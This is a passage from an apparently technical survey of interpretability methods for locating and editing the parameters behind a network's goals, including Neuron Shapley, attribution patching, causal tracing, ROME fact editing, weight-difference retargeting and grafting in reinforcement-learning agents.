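Inception-v3 classified 74% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 38% after Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 highest-scoring filters, and to 8% after they removed the top 20. Removing 20 random filters as a control made no difference. Many of the important filters were in early layers and responded to general features such as colour and texture.

They also looked for filters that matter to a single category, such as zebras or carousels. They scored each filter by its contribution to the network's accuracy on that category, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 20 filters for carousels cut accuracy on carousels to 8% and left overall accuracy intact. Removing the top 20 according to neuron conductance, a rival method that uses gradients, cut carousel accuracy only to 40%.

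Ghorbani and Zou reduced bias in a SqueezeNet network they had trained to classify the gender of celebrities' faces. On a separate set of photographs balanced by gender and race, the network correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women. They scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on half of that set and removed the filters with the most negative scores. On the other half, accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9% and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly.

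The repair made the network better at classifying gender, which it was already trained to do. It resembles retargeting in that changing a few parts improved performance on one measure, but removing a filter cannot give a network a new target, even if it removes something harmful.

A more recent use is closer to the search for goal parameters. In continual learning, a network learns tasks in sequence and tends to forget earlier ones. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026, preprint) describes a method that freezes the highest-scoring filters after each task and lets only the remaining ones learn the next. When the ImageNet categories arrived in 10 batches, the network reached 41.3% accuracy, ahead of the other tested methods that store no old images. With 50 batches, it reached 25.6%.

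A researcher could adapt this design by freezing the neurons that matter most to an agent's skills and training the rest on a new reward. If the agent then pursued the new goal well, training the unfrozen neurons would be enough to redirect it. But those neurons might not have encoded the old goal. In continual learning, the free filters are useful because they have spare capacity to learn something new, and an agent's free neurons could learn the new goal in the same way.

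### The cost for an agent

For Inception-v3, the calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, or about 25,000 core-hours. Each evaluation used a single batch of 128 images. Measuring an agent's return takes more computation because the agent has to play through episodes.

Scoring an agent with 2,976 units, the number of filters in SqueezeNet, requires about 30 million evaluations before truncation, at up to 10,000 samples per unit. If each evaluation consists of 100 one-second episodes, this would take 94 years on one simulator. Truncation might reduce that to about nine years, which a thousand simulators running in parallel could then cut to three or four days. Using fewer episodes per evaluation would make the measurements noisier and so require more samples, offsetting some of the time saved.

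This takes a lot of computation but is possible, unlike the ideal search, because no evaluation involves retraining. The result is coarser, however, because a filter can contain hundreds of weights and its score doesn't show which of them matter. Scoring the parameters of a 5-million-parameter network one by one, at the same rate, would take 50 billion evaluations.

### Dependence is not redirection

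Ablation identifies the parts of a network that a behaviour depends on, but the 2022 definition covers the parts that would redirect the network if they had different values. In a maze agent whose goal is the star, the neurons that detect walls will score highly because the agent cannot reach the star without them, even though an agent whose goal was the gem would need them just as much.

The opposite error is also possible, as the thermostat shows. Suppose the test covers whole temperatures from 11 to 30 degrees, so that turning on the radiator is correct half of the time. Setting the first hidden unit to zero changes nothing, because below 20 degrees both units then give zero and the tie goes to the radiator. It also changes nothing when the second unit is already set to zero. The first unit's Shapley score is therefore zero, and the second unit's is 50 percentage points. Yet changing only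 the first unit's bias, from 20 to 24, moves the target to 22 degrees.

The scores also depend on what replaces a missing unit. Replacing each unit with its average instead of zero changes the scores to 22.5 and 27.5 points. The first unit's average is 2.25, and with that constant in place the thermostat regulates to 22.25 degrees. This ablation therefore gives the network a new target, but a score based on the old reward shows only that accuracy fell from 100% to 90%.

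### Subtracting the scores for two rewards

One possible way to separate goal from capability is to subtract each neuron's score on the gem reward from its score on the star reward. Because the Shapley formula is linear, the result equals the neuron's score on a single reward defined as the star reward minus the gem reward. Neurons that detect walls should help with both rewards, so their scores should cancel out, leaving the neurons specific to stars.

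Ghorbani and Zou used a difference of this kind to study adversarial attacks, which alter an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it. Their measure was the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 cut the success of the original attack from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. (An attacker who knew about the change could still design a new attack.)

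That network already showed both of the behaviors being measured, since it classified clean images well and was easy to fool. But an agent trained only to reach stars earns little from gems, however many of its neurons are present. Suppose it has one neuron for seeing the maze and one for seeking stars, and earns 10 only when both work. The table compares it with an agent that can fetch either object on instruction.

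| Agent and neuron | Score on star reward | Score on gem reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star agent: seeing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Star agent: seeking stars | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Flexible agent: seeing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Flexible agent: seeking stars | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Flexible agent: seeking gems | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Subtraction isolates the goals of the flexible agent but leaves the star agent's scores unchanged. The star agent never uses its ability to see to find gems, so that ability contributes nothing to the gem reward. Subtraction therefore fails on networks trained to pursue a single goal, which are the most interesting cases.

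One could instead fine-tune a copy of the agent on gems and compare each neuron's star score in the original with its gem score in the copy. Seeing would score 5 in both. But additivity applies to two measures of the same network, so it guarantees nothing about this comparison. Fine-tuning may also have changed what a neuron does. Even in the flexible agent, a neuron specific to stars might encode a skill that only stars require, such as recognising yellow.

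### Cheaper scores from gradients

Gradients can replace most of the sampling. They approximate activation patching, in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes. Causal tracing, a method for locating facts in language models, is a variant of activation patching. Testing *n* components by patching takes about *n* forward passes (runs of the network on an input).

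Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If *a* is a component's activation, *δ* is the difference between its values on the two inputs, and *M* is the output of interest, the estimated effect is

Δ ≈ ∇ₐ*M* · *δ*,

the slope of the output with respect to the activation, multiplied by the size of the change. Two forward passes supply the activations. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how to adjust parameters, supplies every slope. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extended the method from components to the connections between them, called edges.

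The slope at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. Suppose the rest of the network computes ReLU(*a* − 1) and the patch raises *a* from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching gives an estimate of zero. Variants that use integrated gradients average the slope at several points between the two values. With five points at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the average slope is 0.6, so the estimate is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

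Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five attention heads (components that move information between words) with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects across fourteen combinations of model and task. Most of the error came from the later layers' nonlinear response to the patch. In one model, a head that ranked 7th by true effect ranked 27th in the estimates.

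Their remedy adds a second-order term, ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*. This takes one more backward pass, whereas Zhang and Wang estimate that applying integrated gradients separately to each head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task. For Llama-3.1-8B on a task of choosing between two names, the term reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5%. On a factual task, the same model's error fell only from 53% to 49%.

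### Benchmarks with known circuits

Researchers may identify the wrong set of components even when they accurately estimate the effect of each one. To test this, they need a network whose circuit they already know. For the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to complete sentences with the correct name using a known circuit.

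The benchmark scores rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings score about 0.5 on average, though the ones in the benchmark happened to score 0.44.

| Method | Passes per pair of inputs | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching of edges | About one per edge | 0.28 |
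| Attribution patching of edges | Two forward, one backward | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over inputs | Grows with the number of steps | 0.71 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | Grows with steps × layers | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | Two forward, one backward | 0.30 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | Grows with the number of steps | 0.62 |

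The exact method did worse than both random and its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because it runs slowly, which forced them to use fewer examples. It also tests edges one at a time, which gives inaccurate results when edges interact. These figures come from one model and one task, so small differences between methods probably mean little. The low scores for whole components are more discouraging for a method that ranks neurons.

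For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, the benchmark measures faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's output when activations from another input replace those outside the circuit. On one of its measures, a perfect match at every circuit size scores 0 and random circuits score roughly 0.7. Edge attribution patching scored between 0.01 and 0.18, and integrated gradients over inputs did best on average.

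Later methods have improved on these results. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses cases like the one in which either neuron is enough. In attention, weight taken from one word passes to others, which can hide the first word's importance and make its gradient vanish. The paper's correction, GIM, approximates changing several attention scores at once. Its developers claimed the best results on the benchmark's circuit track, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition and reports gains from averaging several methods and from discarding edges with unstable effects. It includes no competitors' scores on the model with the known circuit.

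That omission matters because faithfulness is an unreliable substitute. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits by how often each gave the full model's answer on new prompts. For circuits found by four discovery methods, including edge attribution patching, the usual faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The replacement values also mattered, as in the thermostat. In a separate test on altered versions of a published circuit for comparing years, the error rate was 4.4% with replacements from other prompts and 53.4% with zeros.

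Another recent approach is to learn from examples of known circuits. InterpBench is a collection of language models that researchers trained to follow the steps of small programs, so each model's correct circuit is known. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended the collection, trained a network on 25 of its models to recognise circuit edges, and tested it on 16 others. The network's median AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.950 for a second method that they fitted to each model separately. They describe both methods only as competitive with older ones, and they limit their preliminary conclusions to artificial models like these. Training a similar detector for goals would require a collection of networks whose goals are known.

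### Applying the scores to a goal

No published work appears to use Neuron Shapley or attribution patching to find the parameters that encode a network's goal. Researchers have applied these methods to narrower behaviours, such as recognising zebras, choosing a name or adding numbers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer by applying attribution patching to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Like a goal, anchoring can affect answers to many questions, but the model isn't pursuing the anchor.

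A researcher could adapt attribution patching to the maze agent by using two versions of a maze with the star and gem swapped. The output *M* could be the difference between the network's preferences for two moves at a junction, one towards the star and one towards the gem. The return would not work as *M* because gradients cannot normally pass through the simulator. The method would take only three passes per pair of mazes.

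This method would mainly find components that track where the star is. The parameters behind the disposition to seek stars are the same in both versions, as is any activation that encodes only that disposition, so *δ* and the estimated effect would both be zero. Applying the same linear estimate to changes in parameters would avoid this problem, but it would require a second set of parameter values from a network that pursues the other goal.

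## Locating and editing facts in language models

Scoring neurons assumes that a goal sits in particular neurons, which the reply to the 2022 comment warned against. The reply's example of low-rank updates came from ROME, a method that edits facts in language models. Researchers have also used fact editing for the most direct tests of whether locating something in a network helps to change it. They have compared where a model seems to store a fact with where edits to that fact work.

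Facts are well suited to testing model edits. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that a fact has a clear unit (a subject, a relation and an object), a target output and established measures of success. For example, a researcher who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can ask it where the tower is, rephrase the question, and check that the model still places the Louvre in Paris.

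### Causal tracing

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Every layer adds to these vectors in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. The block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

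Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. It compares three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses track of the subject and usually answers wrongly.
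3. In the restored run, the noise remains, but the researcher resets one activation, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the corrupted run to the restored run measures how much the restored activation matters. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer produces a map of how much each activation matters.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalled correctly. Adding noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject's name at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. At that token, feed-forward blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Restoring a single block had almost no effect, so the researchers restored these components ten layers at a time,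 which locates their effects less precisely than restoring whole vectors does.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall a subject's properties as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well.

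### A rank-one edit

Tracing concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues needed another experiment to say anything about weights. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, *W*, as a memory. The vector *k* that enters the matrix is a key, which identifies the subject, and the output *Wk* is the value that the model retrieves. To store a new value *v*\* under the key *k*\*, ROME looks for a matrix *Ŵ* that gives *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* exactly and disturbs the values of existing keys as little as possible. The solution is

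*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

The matrix *C* describes which directions the keys in ordinary text tend to take. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia. *Λ* is a column and (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a rank-one matrix, meaning that each of its rows is a multiple of that row.

The key is an average over several short texts that end with the subject's name. An optimiser searches for the value, a block output that makes the model name the new object without changing how it continues a sentence such as "The Space Needle is a". The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

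A memory with two-number keys and values can illustrate the arithmetic. The first number in each value is the evidence that a landmark is in Rome, and the second is the evidence that it is in Paris. Suppose *W* has rows (1, 1) and (4, 2), and the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 2). The output is (3, 8), so the model answers Paris. To make it answer Rome, the new value should be (8, 3).

If keys in ordinary text point in all directions equally often, *C* drops out of the formula. The difference between the new and old values is (5, −5), and *k*\*ᵀ*k*\* is 1 + 4 = 5, so *Λ* is (1, −1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 2) gives an update with rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Adding the update to the original matrix gives an edited matrix with rows (2, 3) and (3, 0).

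| Subject | Key | Rome and Paris before | Rome and Paris after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 2) | 3, 8 | 8, 3 |
| Louvre | (2, −1) | 1, 6 | 1, 6 |
| Notre-Dame | (2, 1) | 3, 10 | 7, 6 |

The edit leaves the Louvre's value unchanged because the Louvre's key is at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's. Notre-Dame's key overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's, so the edit also changes Notre-Dame's stored location to Rome. In a real model, *C* limits this damage by making the edit smaller along directions that are common in the keys produced by ordinary text.

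### Counting entries and measuring descriptions

The edit changed all four entries of the matrix, but one column and one row describe it completely. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an edit takes 8,192 numbers to specify, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits per number. An edit that changes 10,000 scattered entries in the same matrix takes 400,000 bits, allowing 16 bits for each number and 24 bits for its position.

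| Edit | Entries changed | Length of description |
|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 16,777,216 | 131,072 bits |
| Scattered entries | 10,000 | 400,000 bits |

Counting parameters, as the 2022 definition does, makes the scattered edit about 1,700 times smaller. Measured by description length, it is three times larger.

A search that minimises the number of changed weights may also give a misleading location. In the small example, adding 2.5 and −2.5 to the second column of *W* gives the Eiffel Tower the same value, (8, 3), with half as many changes. That column holds the outgoing weights of one neuron, so the search would identify that neuron as the fact's location. But the Eiffel Tower's key involves both neurons, and the one-neuron edit disturbs other keys more on average.

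Low rank is only one kind of simplicity. Changing the diagonal of the large matrix takes only 4,096 numbers to describe, but that edit can have the highest possible rank. Nor can we infer what the matrix contained before an edit from how short the edit's description is, because a rank-one edit to any other matrix of the same size is equally short. However, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the pattern that a rank-one edit leaves to identify which layer someone has edited with ROME.

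### Tracing against editing, fact by fact

ROME works well on single facts. Meng and colleagues tested it by inserting false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". They counted an edit as successful if the model then assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one, including in paraphrases, and still gave the true answers for similar subjects.

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | False answer preferred | In paraphrases | Similar subjects unaffected |
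|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing "knowledge neurons" | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

The last method uses gradients to select a few neurons, then edits their outgoing weights. This barely changed the model's answers. The result supports the warning about neurons as units, but only for one way of choosing and editing them.

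Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average it worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were largest. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts.

An agreement between averages may not hold for individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing located many of them in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the layers that ROME and its successor usually edit. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and how well a ROME edit worked at each. If tracing finds the place to edit, edits should work better where the effect is stronger.

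Causal tracing effects did not predict how well ROME's edits worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for the model tested, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

That contrast is large partly because ROME works so well. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and objectives, where success varied more. They tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gave under noise, and forcing the true answer from a noisy input like the one used in causal tracing. Across all of these, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2%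 of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the model has gathered at others. They put this as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture, and the thermostat is a small-scale example, since changing any one of four parameters moves its target. On this view, tracing may correctly identify where information about a fact travels without identifying the best place to change the answer. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, and caution that they studied only simple facts in two fairly small models.

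### Neurons, layers or chains

Researchers have also disagreed about how models store facts. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), the claim that individual neurons store facts grew out of the discovery that feed-forward blocks behave like key-value memories. ROME's developers located facts in layers, and others have proposed that chains of connected components store them.

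Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, tested methods for locating facts in neurons, layers and chains on GPT-J. They worded each of 1,000 facts in five ways and ran each method on every version. A method that finds the fact itself should return the same place each time, but the highest overlap they report for any method is 37.3%. (The paper gives inconsistent figures for the individual methods.) Setting the located neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for the same number of random neurons. Editing other layers worked about as well as editing the located one, and the located chains alone produced the right answer only 12.3% of the time.

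*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such methods, provides a more recent example. Causal tracing located the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt introduced the tower.

Tracing may still identify a good general region to edit. Editing methods such as *Moir* (2026) continue to use average tracing effects to choose a block of adjacent layers. Whether this helps depends on the model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the correlation between tracing effects and edit success across layers was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an image-and-text model, edit success was 95.2% when editing the traced layers and 94.8% when editing the last three layers.

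*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that the same layer is best for editing most facts, even when their content differs widely. That layer is convenient to edit, but a successful edit there is little evidence of where the fact was originally stored. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) installed new behaviour by editing attention as well as feed-forward units, though only 10% of the attention edits succeeded, compared with 32% of the feed-forward edits.

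### When the location does matter

These studies mostly judge an edit by the model's outputs. The edit's location seems to matter more when the aim is to remove the old content permanently.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing favours the components that turn a recalled fact into an answer, and can miss the earlier ones that look the fact up. To find where models look up athletes' sports, they trained probes on each layer of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and selected the layers over which the probes' accuracy at reading the sport rose rapidly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to make the models name the wrong sport for a set of athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned equally large sets of components chosen by causal tracing or at random.

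Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions and were harder to undo. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes. Models edited at layers chosen by causal tracing then recovered the true sports of up to 63% of the other half, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited by causal tracing. The advantage of lookup-layer edits was much smaller when the edit changed every player of one sport to golf, and the relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks.

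A stronger test needs a model in which the location of the facts is known. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), a test set for methods that make models forget, uses models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters trained on the personal details of fictitious people. The people were divided into six groups, and each group's details could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods suppressed the details in the models' outputs but mostly changed the wrong weights, and the details resurfaced under attack. A simple method that was given the locations of the correct weights erased the details much more durably.

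When the details are scattered at random, a locating method can't use the network's structure to find them, so these models may be harder to search than ordinary ones. But Boglioni and colleagues avoid the circular argument in much other work, which judges one locating method by the results of another. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), which is also about forgetting, treats evidence about location as one input in choosing which weights to update.

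This suggests also testing how quickly a model's original goal returns when the edited model is retrained on it. A maze agent edited to seek gems instead of stars might head for the gem while the parameters behind its pursuit of stars remain largely intact. A researcher could briefly retrain both this agent and one that had learned only about gems on the star reward in a few mazes, then compare how quickly each starts pursuing stars in other mazes. If the edited agent did so faster, that would suggest the edit had overridden the old goal without replacing it.

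### From facts to goals

Successfully editing a model at one location does not show that the location stored the edited content. The experiment that comes closest to editing a goal concerns truthfulness, a disposition that affects answers to many questions. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to select the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful. The same procedure had a much smaller effect at 16 random heads, so the selected heads seemed special.

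That impression depended on a poor edit, as Wang and Veitch showed when they next trained the best rank-one edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as editing all the heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 randomly chosen heads tested one at a time, five were each enough on their own, though none had stood out in the probing results. When testing parameters thought to encode a goal, a size-matched control therefore has to give the random parameters an equally well-trained edit. Reusing the kind of change that suits the chosen parameters would make them look better than they are.

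The analogy between facts and goals is limited, chiefly because a fact has only a few correct outputs. ROME can search for a value that makes the model output "Rome". The right move toward a gem depends on the maze, so an edit can't target a single move, and it would need a key that is present in every maze. This also makes overriding harder. Editing a late layer can force one answer about the Eiffel Tower, but forcing one move would leave the agent stuck against a wall. If a small edit sends an agent to gems as competently as a specialist, it is probably supplying a target that the rest of the network can use. That would be better evidence than a changed fact, though the truthfulness result suggests that several sites might supply the target equally well.

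Goals may also be more spread out than facts. Like a rule, a goal has to apply to many cases. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing on GPT-J and located a rule's formula and verbal description in layers 2–4, but particular instances of the rule in layers 13–15. Its method edits both groups of layers.

Something broad might be easier to locate than a single fact. Huang and colleagues, who could not locate single facts reliably, report a 96.42% overlap in the neurons they identified for a set of mathematics problems. But those neurons support a skill, and retargeting a network means changing its goals while leaving its skills intact. *CounterMoral* (2026) comes closer to values by using ROME to edit moral judgements, but it edits a default layer without first tracing where the judgements are stored, so it does not test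 whether they can be located. A moral judgement is also still a short output, and a model that condemns theft when asked might still steal when it acts.

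## Retraining on a new reward and comparing the weights

One way to look for the weights that encode an agent's goal is to train the agent on one reward, continue training it in the same environment on another, and compare the weights before and after the second round of training. The agent shouldn't have to relearn how the environment works, so the weights that change most may be the ones that encode the goal. Unlike fact editing, this method doesn't require anyone to specify the right output, because the agent finds the right moves by trial and error.

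Three researchers have tried versions of this on small agents.

### Subtracting a weight change

In *Trying to isolate objectives* (2023), Arun Jose, writing as Jozdien, wanted to map how relevant each weight is to an agent's objective. He trained an agent on a reward A for long enough that it should have had little left to learn about its environment, then on a reward B until it performed reasonably well. The change in the weights is Δ = θ_B − θ_A, where θ_A and θ_B are the weights at the end of each stage.

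The weight difference Δ includes changes to the agent's habits as well as any change to its objective. Training builds habits of acting in particular ways in particular situations, and habits that suit reward A have to change for reward B. The two kinds of change can't be told apart from Δ alone. Δ would consist mostly of the new objective if the agent instead worked out each move from a model of the world and a separate objective.

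Jose tried to get around this by subtracting the change from the first agent:

θ\* = θ_A − Δ = 2θ_A − θ_B.

Adding Δ to the first agent's weights gives an agent that seeks B, so Jose reasoned that subtracting Δ might give one that avoids B. He expected the subtraction to damage the agent's policy too, so he planned to retrain the agent briefly afterward, for example on reward A. Any tendency to avoid B should then become visible. None appeared, but Jose left his graphs out of the post, so it is hard to judge how weak a tendency the test could have detected.

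He later thought he had wrongly assumed a linear relationship between weights and rewards, in which reversing a change to the weights reverses its effect. This assumption can fail even in a cleanly designed network. Suppose retraining raises the thermostat's target from 20 to 22 degrees by changing its biases from 20 and −20 to 22 and −22. Subtracting that change from the original biases gives 18 and −18, and a target of 18. But retraining could also have reached 22 by raising only the first bias, from 20 to 24. Subtracting that change from the original lowers the first bias to 16, which leaves the target at 20.

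The maze planner behaves more strangely. Its evaluation function measures the distance *m* − *s* between mouse and star, and retraining it on gems replaces this with *m* − *g*. Subtracting the change from the original function gives *m* − 2*s* + *g*, which is zero when *m* = 2*s* − *g*. The mouse therefore heads for the point on the opposite side of the star from the gem, at the same distance. If the star is in column 3 and the gem in column 5, it heads for column 1. Nobody chose this target, and the mouse doesn't avoid the gem on its way there.

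Jose names several other changes that could hide the signal. Training on B might make the agent's model of the world more detailed where it matters for B, compress that model more efficiently, or lead the agent to a new way of reasoning. He also admits that he gave too little thought to choosing rewards unrelated to each other.

He suspected that the interference was a matter of degree, and proposed training many copies of the first agent on different rewards and averaging the changes to their weights. Changes specific to one reward should average out, leaving the changes that occur whenever the objective changes. This would work on the maze planner. If each of ten copies switched from the star to a different object, the averaged change would be full-sized at the weights that read the star's position and only a tenth as large at the weights for each new object. In a trained agent, however,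 every copy might have to unlearn the same star-seeking habits, and averaging would preserve those changes too.

Jose did not report testing the plan. A commenter suggested chess with varying rules as a better setting, because it seems to require search to play well and still lets the experimenter change the objective.

### Alternating between blue and purple keys

Another researcher made an agent switch goals repeatedly during training. The agent moved around a four-by-four grid containing a blue key, a purple key, a key of another colour and an obstacle that moved at random. The network that chose its actions had four layers and a hidden width of 128 units. In blue phases, the agent earned a reward of nearly 1 for picking up the blue key and 0.1 for either of the others. Purple phases swapped the rewards for the blue and purple keys. Picking up any key ended the episode. Hitting the obstacle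 also ended it, with a reward of −1.

The reward switched after each phase of 15 training rounds, or about 246,000 steps. The return usually dropped at the start of a phase and then climbed to between 0.9 and 0.95 by the end. This pattern held across ten random seeds, although performance worsened for a while in some. Early in training, the agent needed more than one phase to reach a return of 0.9 on either colour, so it must later have been keeping something between phases that helped with both. The researcher guessed that the network had a modular representation of its goal.

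This design avoids some of the problems with Jose's. An agent that always fetches the purple key earns only about 0.1 in a blue phase, so the two rewards separate the goals. By the later phases, the agent has already learned to move around and avoid the obstacle, so the weight changes after a switch should reflect less new learning. The repeated switches would also let researchers distinguish weights that move back and forth with the rewarded colour from weights that drift in one direction.

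However, fast switching doesn't show that the goal occupies only a few weights, since small changes to all of them could redirect the agent just as quickly. The post doesn't locate the goal. Its author planned to find it and edit it so that the agent would collect, say, yellow keys, which it had never learned to seek. If that failed, the author planned to copy the goal from a blue-seeking version of the network into a purple-seeking one. There appears to be no follow-up reporting either experiment.

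### Grafting a skill

Copying weights from one version of a network into another is called grafting. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, introduced it to find where a language model keeps a skill that it learns in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with roughly 100 million parameters, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then built a grafted model from the two versions:

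θ_grafted = *γ* ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − *γ*) ⊙ θ_original,

where *γ* is a list with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for each weight to leave alone, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The grafted model gets no further training, so it can only have a skill that the copied values supply.

Fine-tuning has already found the new values, so the search only has to choose which weights to copy. To make this choice, Panigrahi and colleagues let each entry of *γ* take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusted the entries with only 100 steps of gradient descent, starting from the weights that had moved most during fine-tuning.

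Copying fewer than 8,500 fine-tuned weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance on average. In experiments with larger training sets, average scores fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on two-sentence tasks. When so few weights were copied, learning which ones to copy worked much better than choosing those that had moved most or choosing at random.

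Success also depended on the training method. Small grafts worked after fine-tuning with ordinary gradient descent, but not after fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a widely used alternative, unless Panigrahi and colleagues added a penalty on the total absolute change in the weights. A skill may therefore be easy to locate partly because of how the model was trained.

They also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and located the weights for each task separately. These sets of weights overlapped little, though those for similar tasks overlapped somewhat more. Grafting one task's set helped only with that task and closely related ones, while grafting the sets for a group of tasks together kept about 70% of the improvement on those tasks. This suggests that fine-tuning can store skills in fairly separate sets of weights, at least when the skills are as distinct as judging sentiment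 and detecting paraphrases.

### Grafting goals in Craftax

Thomas Bush applied the technique to an agent's goals in a study that he published as both *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* and *Searching for Goals*. The agent played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Bush chose it because he thought it might encourage a general ability to reason about goals. The game has no single final goal, different tasks use the same skills, and many tasks depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent has to collect wood and build a crafting table before it can make a pickaxe.

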